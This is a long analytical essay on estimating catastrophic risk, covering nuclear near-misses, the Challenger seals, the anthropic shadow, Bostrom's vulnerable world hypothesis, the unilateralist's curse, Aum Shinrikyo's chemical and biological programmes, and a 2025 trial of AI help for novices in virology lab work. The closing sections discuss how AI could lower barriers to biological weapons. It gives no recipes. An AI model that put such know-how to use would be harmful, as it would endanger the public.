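Hellman's lower limit holds on Kennedy's or Lundgren's figures but not on Bundy's. For such crises alone to produce a risk of 1 per cent a year, each would need a 66 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, which is more than Kennedy feared. Smaller crises and false alarms would add some risk, so 1 per cent is possible, but the evidence from Cuba does not establish it.

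### Warnings or working safeguards?

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, when a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 earlier flights could not show which estimate was right, because 24 successes in a row were 79 per cent likely at the engineers' rate and nearly certain at the managers'.

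The seals provided better evidence. On several earlier flights hot gas had leaked past them and eroded the rubber, and officials took the safe return of those flights as proof that the erosion was acceptable. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment the seal did not fail until it was cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam on a new bridge, he wrote, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could rule out three times as much on the next one.

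Both accidents support the pessimistic reading of near failures. But people study Concorde's tyres and *Challenger*'s seals because disasters followed, so these two cases cannot show how often similar warnings occur without a disaster.

On the optimistic reading, the chain of events stopped in 1962 because there were enough checks to stop it. Officers talked to one another, Moscow tightened its orders, and Kennedy held back after the U-2 was lost. Nuclear forces have several layers of checks because their designers expect some to fail, so an event that gets through two layers and stops at the third may show that the system works. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites scholars who disagree completely about how close such incidents have come to nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many came quite close, while Tertrais argued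 in 2017 that none had since the Second World War.

Lundgren's estimate of the risk of nuclear war depends heavily on how one incident is classified. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence and standard procedure required him to report an attack. Lundgren counts the incident as a failure because the system gave a false warning and Petrov stopped it by breaking the rules, though one could also say that the human check worked. With the incident counted as a failure, false alarms and accidents had a 34.9 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war during the Cold War. Without the incident in the model, the chance is 14.6 per cent.

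Some kinds of evidence could separate the two readings. One is whether whatever stopped the chain of events was there for that purpose and would be there next time. The codes on the Soviet long-range missiles meet this test, but Petrov's gut feeling does not, and neither does Arkhipov's presence, since he could be on only one of the four submarines. Another is whether anyone understood the remaining margin, which Feynman said was not the case with the seals.

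A third kind of evidence is whether near failures become rarer as people repair their causes. Feynman found a good example in the shuttle's main engines, which had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second. The engineers had studied each failure and tried to fix it. This kind of learning is harder with nuclear weapons because the people involved often keep quiet. Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years, and Americans learned of the tactical warheads 30 years after the crisis. The list of recent near failures is probably incomplete too.

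### How much the estimates vary

Baum and colleagues compiled what may be the largest public list of incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, with 60 entries. They decline to say how close each one came, because specialists disagree, and they give no probability of nuclear war because estimating one would take too much guesswork.

Their caution is reasonable, because a long list of incidents is by itself weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war. If 60 incidents had each carried a 10 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 0.2 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been 55 per cent. So the more incidents one counts, the safer the average incident must have been. The same 5 per cent test as before gives an upper limit of 4.9 per cent per incident. With a little less than one incident a year, that is about 4 per cent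 a year, almost the same limit as the clean record gave. Near failures improve the estimate only if one can judge how close they came to war.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a crisis is to escalate to nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops with a total of 36 experts, including nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters. They considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance that each crisis would pass a series of thresholds, from 100 more deaths to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one of the crises with China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by 20 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 billion billion. If that crisis happened once a second, one expert's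 estimate implied an all-out war after about 11 seconds, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Part of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Five steps at 10 per cent each give a chance of 1 in 100,000, but five at 1 per cent give 1 in 10 billion. Any method built on accident chains has this weakness, and Hellman now uses fewer steps than he did in 2008, partly to leave less room for error. The experts also disagreed about how a war would start. On average, each attributed 70 to 75 per cent of the risk of all-out war to a single route, but for every crisis the group named at least five different routes as the most likely. Specialist knowledge made no difference to the estimates.

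The study also cites eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, estimated the chance of dying within the next month from a Russian nuclear explosion over London. Their answers ran from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a range of nearly seven orders of magnitude. Forecasters normally improve by checking their predictions against events, but for nuclear war they have almost nothing to check against. The spread does not show that the risk is low, but it means that nobody should treat a figure such as 1 per cent as a measurement.

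### The anthropic shadow

Some of the evidence might be missing because nobody could have lived to see it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name. People can look back only on histories that someone survived, so they may underestimate the risk of disasters that kill everyone.

Suppose there was a probability *P* that a certain disaster would have happened by now, and a probability *Q* that humanity would survive it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with the disaster in their past is

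*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, this comes to about 9 per cent, so people who estimated the risk from their own past would put it far too low.

Critics reply that survival is evidence. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the effect does not bias estimates from the historical record. Eighty years of survival favour an annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by about two to one, and 80 years without nuclear war are equally strong evidence about the risk of nuclear war. The shadow appears only if we take our own existence for granted before comparing the risks. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner survives because every member of a large firing squad misses. He could not have observed the other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to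 miss. This reply seems right to the extent that we might not have existed, though philosophers still disagree about when our existence counts as evidence.

Even if the critics are wrong, the anthropic shadow is weak for disasters that leave many people alive. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in the past 80 years would have been about 55 per cent. If humanity had a 99 per cent chance of surviving such a war, the share of surviving histories with a nuclear war in their past would still be about 55 per cent. If the war killed half the population and we counted living people instead of histories, about 38 per cent of them would have a nuclear war in their past. Some bias would remain, but a clean record would still be informative.

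The anthropic shadow also hides near failures much less than it hides extinction. Suppose a near failure had a 50 per cent chance of happening and, if it happened, a 25 per cent chance of going on to kill everyone. Then 43 per cent of surviving histories would include a near failure that stopped in time, which is not far from the true 50 per cent. Near failures may therefore be the best evidence available about a technology that could kill everyone, provided that the people who see them report them.

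## Bostrom's thought experiment of an easily made nuclear weapon

Few people could have started a nuclear war in 1962, and nearly all of them answered to a government. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a history in which a bomb can be made without either material.

In September 1933 Leo Szilard read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version, which he calls "easy nukes", Szilard also realizes that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, will produce a nuclear explosion. The rest of the story follows attempts to contain the discovery.

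Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret. He has to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the secret. Other people would have the same idea anyway, and before long any inventive science student could work it out.

He then goes to the government and, as in real history, enlists Albert Einstein to write with him to President Roosevelt. The real government responded by building the bomb. Suppose instead that Roosevelt bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. He cannot explain the ban in public without giving the secret away, so he has no good answer to the legal and political challenges that follow. Universities close their physics departments, and the physicists who lose their jobs wonder what the danger is. Some of them figure it out and tell colleagues to impress them, or publish because they think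 the ban is wrong. Even if nobody in America talks, physicists abroad make the same discovery.

The last resort is to remove the materials. Governments could ban glass production and seize batteries, but pieces of glass would lie around for years, and the political will to try would probably come only after the first few cities had been destroyed. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many more cities. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people live without electricity or glass, and the police raid homes and execute on the spot anyone who has the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. If the survivors relearn how to make glass and generate electricity, the danger returns.

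The weakest step in the thought experiment is probably the failure of secrecy. Bostrom says Szilard had some success with secrecy in real life, though some physicists wanted to publish or thought openness sacred. He calls other attempts at scientific self-censorship half-hearted and ineffectual, but admits successful ones might leave no public trace. So the known cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it is. This doesn't help much with easy nukes, because the secret would have to hold in every country for as long as people studied physics.

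### The hypothesis and its three conditions

The story shows what would follow from such a discovery, but it gives no reason to expect one. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the further claim that, if technological development continues, civilization will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition combines limited policing, limited global governance and diverse motives, including those of the apocalyptic residual. Policing counts as limited unless states can make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, particularly something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.

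The hypothesis includes no date and does not imply that civilization is doomed. A vulnerable world could survive by changing one of the three conditions, and Bostrom thinks that better policing, global governance or both could stabilize most vulnerabilities. Inventing an affordable protection can also close a vulnerability. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

### Four types of vulnerability

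Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable, and a single defection is not enough in all of them.

| Type | Example | Who causes the devastation | Is one defection enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups with very unusual motives | Only if one act can devastate civilization |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors with ordinary motives | Yes |
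| 2b | Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight damage | No |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | People who think the technology is safe | One act is enough, but it need not break any restraint |

In Bostrom's second example, a nuclear first strike is safe for the attacker. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after an attack. Bostrom imagines instead that submarines were easy to track, that one warhead could destroy other warheads over a wide area, and that nobody could detect a launch. Each government would then fear that the other was about to strike, and even a peaceful one might decide to strike first. He suggests that a race to build advanced AI could create similar pressure, with each developer launching a risky system for fear that a more reckless rival would launch first.

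In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. The harm comes from total emissions, so no single polluter matters. Bostrom guesses that if an action saved each person even 1 per cent of their income, half the world might take it. In this case, a record in which most people hold back is reassuring, because the outcome depends on what most people do.

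The last example is a physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible. In Bostrom's definition of this type, the people responsible would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they misjudged the danger. A history of restraint gives no protection here, since nobody saw a reason to hold back.

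### Moderately easy nukes and moderately easy bio-doom

The number of defections it takes for a type 1 technology to devastate civilization depends on how much damage each one does. Bostrom compares two scenarios in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In "moderately easy nukes" they make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, while in "moderately easy bio-doom" they make a biological agent that kills billions when released at a single point.

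Bostrom thinks civilization might well survive the first of these technologies, since most cities would probably escape. This is plausible because his threshold for deaths is 15 per cent of the world's people, or about 1.2 billion, and reaching it would take about 12,000 bombs if each killed 100,000 people. The attacks would probably reach his economic threshold much sooner, but governments would still have time to hunt for the teams after the early attacks. With the biological agent, the first successful attack would already be far past the threshold, and Bostrom expects civilization would probably last only a few years.

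Bostrom summarizes the rule as a trade-off. A technology creates this kind of vulnerability if it makes moderate harm, something like the loss of a city, extremely easy, or extreme harm moderately easy. In the original easy nukes story, no single person could devastate civilization, because carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities would be very hard. But hundreds of people acting separately, each for their own reasons, could each destroy one city.

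### The chance that at least one actor succeeds

Suppose that *N* actors are able to use a weapon, that a share *q* of them are willing, and that a willing actor succeeds with probability *r*. If they act independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *qr*)^*N*

This follows from the survival formula Sotos used, with his single probability split into willingness and success. When *qr* is small, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on *Nqr*, the expected number of successes. One willing person among a million capable actors is about as dangerous as one among a thousand.

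Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment could deter. He doesn't measure this share, and nobody else seems to have either. The table uses exactly one in a million, assumes that everyone willing to use the weapon succeeds, and then halves the willing share.

| Capable actors | Chance of at least one success | Chance if half as many are willing |
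|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0009% | 0.00045% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | more than 99.9% | 99.3% |

The risk is about 0.001 per cent with nine capable actors, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons, and 63 per cent with a million, even though people are no more violent in the second case.

The figure for nine is not a realistic estimate of the risk from nuclear states, though. Leaders are not a random sample of humanity, and a government may have strong reasons to strike first that a private person lacks. Also, more than nine people could launch a weapon. Bostrom cites the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who says American presidents delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command for a significant part of the Cold War.

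A technology can move down the table without anyone intending harm. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* points out that biotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, needs no heavy industry, and that software will bring it within reach of more people by making it easier to use. Easier tools would also raise *r* for those who could already use it badly, so both factors would grow.

### Why halving the apocalyptic residual helps so little

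Bostrom argues that halving the number of people who want to cause destruction, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk from this type of technology by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the technology will be, so nobody knows how many willing people it would take to cause a catastrophe. He suggests treating each order of magnitude of destructiveness as about equally likely. A new weapon might be about as likely to let an average person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

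Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is willing. If devastation takes one attacker, or ten, or a thousand, then cutting the 8,000 to 4,000 prevents nothing. It helps only if devastation takes more than 4,000 and no more than 8,000. When every order of magnitude between 1 and 8,000 is equally likely, that band contains

log 2 / log 8,000 ≈ 7.7 per cent

of the dangerous cases, which is in the middle of Bostrom's range.

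This calculation assumes that everyone can use the technology. If only a few people can, halving the willing share reduces the risk far more, by almost exactly half in the upper rows of the table. Bostrom accepts this. Careful selection of people is a good defence while the technology remains difficult to use. For example, a dangerous biological technique might at first require a particular kind of laboratory, and screening the people who work there could make a real difference for several years.

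### Well-meaning actors who judge separately

All of this assumes that somebody wants to do harm, but in the easy nukes story a physicist might also publish the secret because they believe the public ought to know. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this kind of case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, everyone wants to take a step only if it would be good for all, but each person judges its value with some random error.

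If ten people are each right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With 50 people it is 92 per cent. Nobody in the group is selfish or biased, and their average judgement may be excellent, but the most optimistic person decides what happens.

Bostrom and his co-authors give several historical examples. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.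 In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy. Their readers still had no plutonium or enriched uranium, but publication would have been enough to arm them if the bomb had been made of glass and metal.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, replies that the result applies only to people who act naively on their own judgement. Suppose that 15 scientists, each right 75 per cent of the time, must separately decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be harmful or useful. If each acts on her own judgement, a harmful paper will be published 98.7 per cent of the time. But a careful scientist who favours publication would notice that her choice matters only if the other 14 have all decided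 against it, which is strong evidence that she is wrong. If everyone reasons this way and keeps quiet, their silence stops being evidence. They can avoid this problem if each scientist who favours publication publishes only about 15 per cent of the time. A harmful paper would then be published about 43 per cent of the time. If they voted, the majority would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

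People who reason well can weaken the curse without talking to each other, and a group that can talk nearly removes it. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend such methods, under what they call a principle of conformity, which says that people who could act alone should hold back enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), sums up one form of the principle as "comply in action, defy in thought". Voting is a problem when the dangerous step is revealing a secret, because the voters have to know the secret first, and they may not know who the other voters are.

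Conformity also has drawbacks. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes the paper's concession that the historical record does not clearly support its principle of conformity. Some people who broke with a consensus were right. The model also works in reverse, so a group will take too few good steps if any member can veto them. This bias against action is useful for a weapon. If a launch needs the agreement of three officers and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly agreeing, all three will wrongly agree about once in 8,000 cases.

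### Whether enough people want mass destruction

Most people who use large-scale violence want something from it, such as territory or a change of government, and others can often bargain with or deter them. Far fewer want destruction for its own sake, and they may also be less capable, because small, isolated groups attract fewer skilled people.

The formula can be used to test this objection. If only one person in 100 million is both willing and able to succeed, the risk among a million capable people falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, but among 100 million capable people it is 63 per cent again. The rarity of such motives is therefore very good protection while only specialists can use a technology, but poor protection once anybody can. Bostrom notes that hackers already attack city services for money, ideology or curiosity, though he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear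 weapon. Some of the only direct evidence about skill comes from groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that sought nuclear and biological weapons.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), soon after a version of Bostrom's paper appeared. He says he has yet to see a data series showing that the damage small groups can do with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes has grown over time. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams. He found no strong trend in the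 damage that small actors can do.

This is good evidence against a steady slide towards easy nukes, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, mainly because of nuclear weapons, and nobody could have predicted that from the progress of chemical explosives. But states with large industries gained this power, and Hanson could fairly add that individuals have not yet made a comparable jump.

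He also warns that "bad cases make bad law". If we plan around an unlikely catastrophe that stronger government would prevent, we may ignore an equally unlikely one that stronger government would cause. Bostrom lists some of the dangers of stronger government but says almost nothing about how to weigh them.

### Whether defences keep up

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that defences improve along with weapons. Better vaccines and protective equipment would reduce the threat of an engineered plague. Even easy nukes might be survivable if people lived very spread out in buildings that resisted explosions. He thinks each dangerous technology probably has at least one antidote. In his view, a society should therefore develop many technologies at once and quickly, because the antidote is then more likely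 to arrive before the danger or soon after it.

Suppose a danger appears 20 years before its antidote, and each year in between carries a 5 per cent risk of devastation. The chance of surviving until the antidote arrives is 36 per cent. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to ten years and the chance rises to 60 per cent. But if so many people can use the weapon that the risk is 50 per cent a year, doubling the pace raises the chance of survival only from about one in a million to one in a thousand. Faster research also does little if the delay comes from manufacturing the antidote or persuading people to use it.

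Tabarrok's confidence that the antidotes exist is harder to defend. He argues that harmless inventions outnumber civilization-destroying ones so heavily that every destructive one must have an antidote among them. But having many harmless inventions doesn't mean that any of them stops a particular weapon. Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons, for instance. Small drones could pose a similar problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, and reports that a swarm is currently much cheaper to build than to defend against.

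Bostrom proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Tabarrok objects that the people most likely to obey a ban are those who would have used the technology safely. If governments banned a cheaper, laser-based way of enriching uranium, power companies would comply and North Korea might not. This is a serious problem for voluntary restraint in general, which tends to remove careful actors and leave careless ones. But the objection applies less to techniques with no peaceful use, and a delay can still help if a defence is nearly ready.

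### What the urn assumes

Bostrom introduces his hypothesis with an urn of balls that stand for possible inventions. People can draw balls but cannot put them back. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it.

Critics can fairly object that the urn picture assumes its conclusion. If the urn holds a black ball and people keep drawing, somebody will eventually draw it, but the dispute is about whether the urn holds one. The record of past draws does not settle this. After *n* clean draws, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next *n* are also clean at (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about half, however large *n* is. An optimist can reply that inventions were much more likely to be harmless from the start than Laplace's rule assumes, and the record cannot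 rule that out either.

The urn metaphor is also wrong in ways that matter. Tabarrok points out that in the simplest urn each draw is independent, whereas a good vaccine can make a later pathogen harmless. Bostrom admits that the metaphor has limits and suggests giving the balls different textures, so that people get a clue to the colour before they draw. The physicist Michael Nielsen observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets, so the laws of physics alone do not make any invention a black ball.

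Nielsen nonetheless takes the hypothesis seriously. He considers the common objection that if an easy way to destroy the world existed, it would already have happened by chance. This holds for processes that occur often in nature, but not for arrangements of matter so numerous that hardly any have occurred naturally, because people who understand the physics can search for the dangerous ones directly. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, and the idea would seem absurd to them. Once their chemists learned enough to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one person could set the whole surface alight.

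He also gives the real example of a one-kiloton explosion, whose energy would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Nuclear weapons are expensive because the materials are hard to make, and physicists had no way of knowing that before they studied the details. Such examples make it unreasonable to dismiss the hypothesis, but they don't make it likely. Nielsen offers an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear.

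### Between easy and difficult

The thought experiment takes the most extreme case, and conclusions from it may not hold for technologies that are only somewhat easier to make than real nuclear weapons. In one variation, a bomb needs only ordinary uranium and conventional explosives. Uranium is much scarcer than glass, and governments could guard the mines. Individuals would rarely get a bomb, but almost any determined state could.

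As a very rough guide, the nuclear record suggests a yearly risk of about 0.2 per cent for each nuclear-armed state. If 200 states had bombs and each carried the same risk, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in a given year would be about 33 per cent. That would be terrible, and one attack might escalate into a general war. But most would destroy a city or less, and governments could respond to each before the next. Bostrom expects that losing a few great cities would create strong public support for drastic measures, including the worldwide surveillance he considers as a remedy.

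Under these conditions, people learn something from a failure and can still act after the first defection. It is less certain that governments would act. Bostrom notes that both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility, yet achieved only limited disarmament.

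## Aum Shinrikyo and how hard mass killing has been for small groups

Bostrom's thought experiment assumes that some people want mass destruction and that the means are easy to get. The best-documented real case for testing both assumptions is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried to kill large numbers of people in the 1990s. Much of the public evidence about its weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody seems to have questioned key members in detail about the biological programme before these interviews.

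### Money, staff and aims

Shoko Asahara founded the group in 1984 as a yoga school in Tokyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. The article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* reports that it had about 50,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia, and more than $1 billion in assets. The sect spent only part of that wealth on weapons, but Bleek says it was willing to spend millions of dollars on them.

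Aum also had scientists. *オウム真理教*, the Japanese second edition of the study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), profiles six leaders who were deeply involved in the weapons work. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had done graduate research on viruses. The others included a chemist with a master's degree, a doctor, and a physicist who had worked in a steel company's research department.

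Asahara first claimed that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, and later that only they would survive it. In 1990 the sect spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election in which he won 1,783 votes. After this defeat, he decided to bring about the apocalypse.

By then the leaders had already killed. In 1989 they strangled a member who wanted to leave, and later that year they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Danzig and colleagues found that the leaders easily drew others into violence and isolated or killed those who objected. Nobody openly resisted the move to microbes and chemicals. Schelling had hoped that a terrorist group with a nuclear bomb would argue for weeks and decide not to set it off. Aum gives little support to that hope, since its members had plenty of time to talk and kept going.

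### What the weapons did

The biological programme failed. In 1990 the sect produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain a deadly toxin. Members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the sect tried a different microbe, again without harming anyone. Bleek reports that Asahara concluded American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

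The chemical programme did kill people. Members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people, and hospitals treated about 6,000. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the website of CNAS, the think tank that published the study, gives a death toll of 20 for the two attacks. Later counts reach 22 because one victim of each attack died years afterwards.

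### Willing, but far from able

Aum strongly supports the premise that somebody would commit such an act. Its members may not have belonged to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, because they expected to survive the destruction, but that distinction would hardly have mattered to everyone else.

The case also gives a very rough check on how common such people are. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes in person. In a country of about 125 million, that is roughly one person in ten million, a tenth of the one-in-a-million share used in the earlier table. This estimate could be too low, because it leaves out willing people who never found a group to join, or too high, because Japan had the worst known case and most of the dozen might never have hurt anybody without Asahara.

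Aum's record suggests that mass killing is hard for small groups. The sect killed 20 people in the two attacks, while killing 15 per cent of the world's people in 1995 would have meant about 860 million deaths. Bleek calls the biological failure "over determined", meaning that several obstacles would each have been enough to cause it. The sect probably never obtained a dangerous microbe. If it had, it would probably have struggled to grow it, to avoid infecting its own members and to spread it effectively. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, also took the failure of such a rich and motivated group as a sign that mass killing with microbes is difficult.

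Many people drew the opposite conclusion at the time. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. They were wrong, as Snow was about nuclear bombs.

But one case cannot show that the task is nearly impossible. Bleek counts only two known attempts by private actors to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001. Neither caused mass casualties. Even if such attempts succeeded 78 per cent of the time, two failures in a row would happen about one time in 20, so the count alone rules out very little. How Aum failed is better evidence, though some of the reasons were specific to the group. Asahara gave authority to loyal followers who were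 poor judges of the work, and they exaggerated their progress to please him.

Danzig and colleagues also warn against taking comfort from the failures. Danzig compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which "some chambers are loaded". The sect kept going despite repeated accidents, and its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack showed. The doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, thought that the sect would have been mass-producing sarin within a few more years. The public can usually learn from near failures, but in this case the attackers were learning from them while the public did not know that anything had happened.

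Ordinary police work would probably have stopped Aum earlier, but the authorities did little of it. When the sect sprayed its second microbe from a roof in a residential area, neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The little policing that did happen had a large effect. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the sect, fearing a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

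### Tacit knowledge

One explanation for Aum's failure is that it lacked tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and cannot easily learn from texts. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas someone with suitable training can make a chemical agent by following a recipe. Endo had worked with viruses and had little experience with bacteria.

Secrecy made Aum Shinrikyo's difficulties worse. A small core group did most of the work, which kept the programme hidden but cut it off from people with the right skills. Any group that wants to commit mass killing has the same problem, because each expert it recruits might go to the police.

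An AI model that can teach laboratory skills and diagnose mistakes could weaken both barriers, since the group would need fewer experts. Companies can monitor the models they run themselves but have much less control over open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run.

Models already do well on written tests. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) describes a 322-question exam about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent. Novices who used models scored 28 per cent, better than the experts but only about half what the models scored alone. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safety measures because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological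 weapons. This was a precaution and did not establish that the models provide such help. Measuring that requires putting novices in a laboratory.

### The novice trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, do laboratory work. The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety filters. Each person attempted five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in virus. They received goals but no instructions,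 and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four did with AI and five without, so the group with AI did very slightly worse, but chance easily explains the gap. The clearest difference was in one of those tasks, keeping human cells alive and growing.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
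| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a large help.

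Small gains could matter a lot if they multiplied across the steps of a project. A project with five steps, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would be completed about three times in 10,000. At 40 per cent each, it would be completed about once in 100. Multiplying the chance of success at every step by 1.4 would make completing all five more than five times as likely. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the estimated gain for completing the three core tasks together was only 1.3 times, though the interval for that estimate is also wide.

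More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be hard. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos seem to convey some of the skill that texts cannot, so the barrier of tacit knowledge had probably already fallen since Aum's time, even before anyone used AI.

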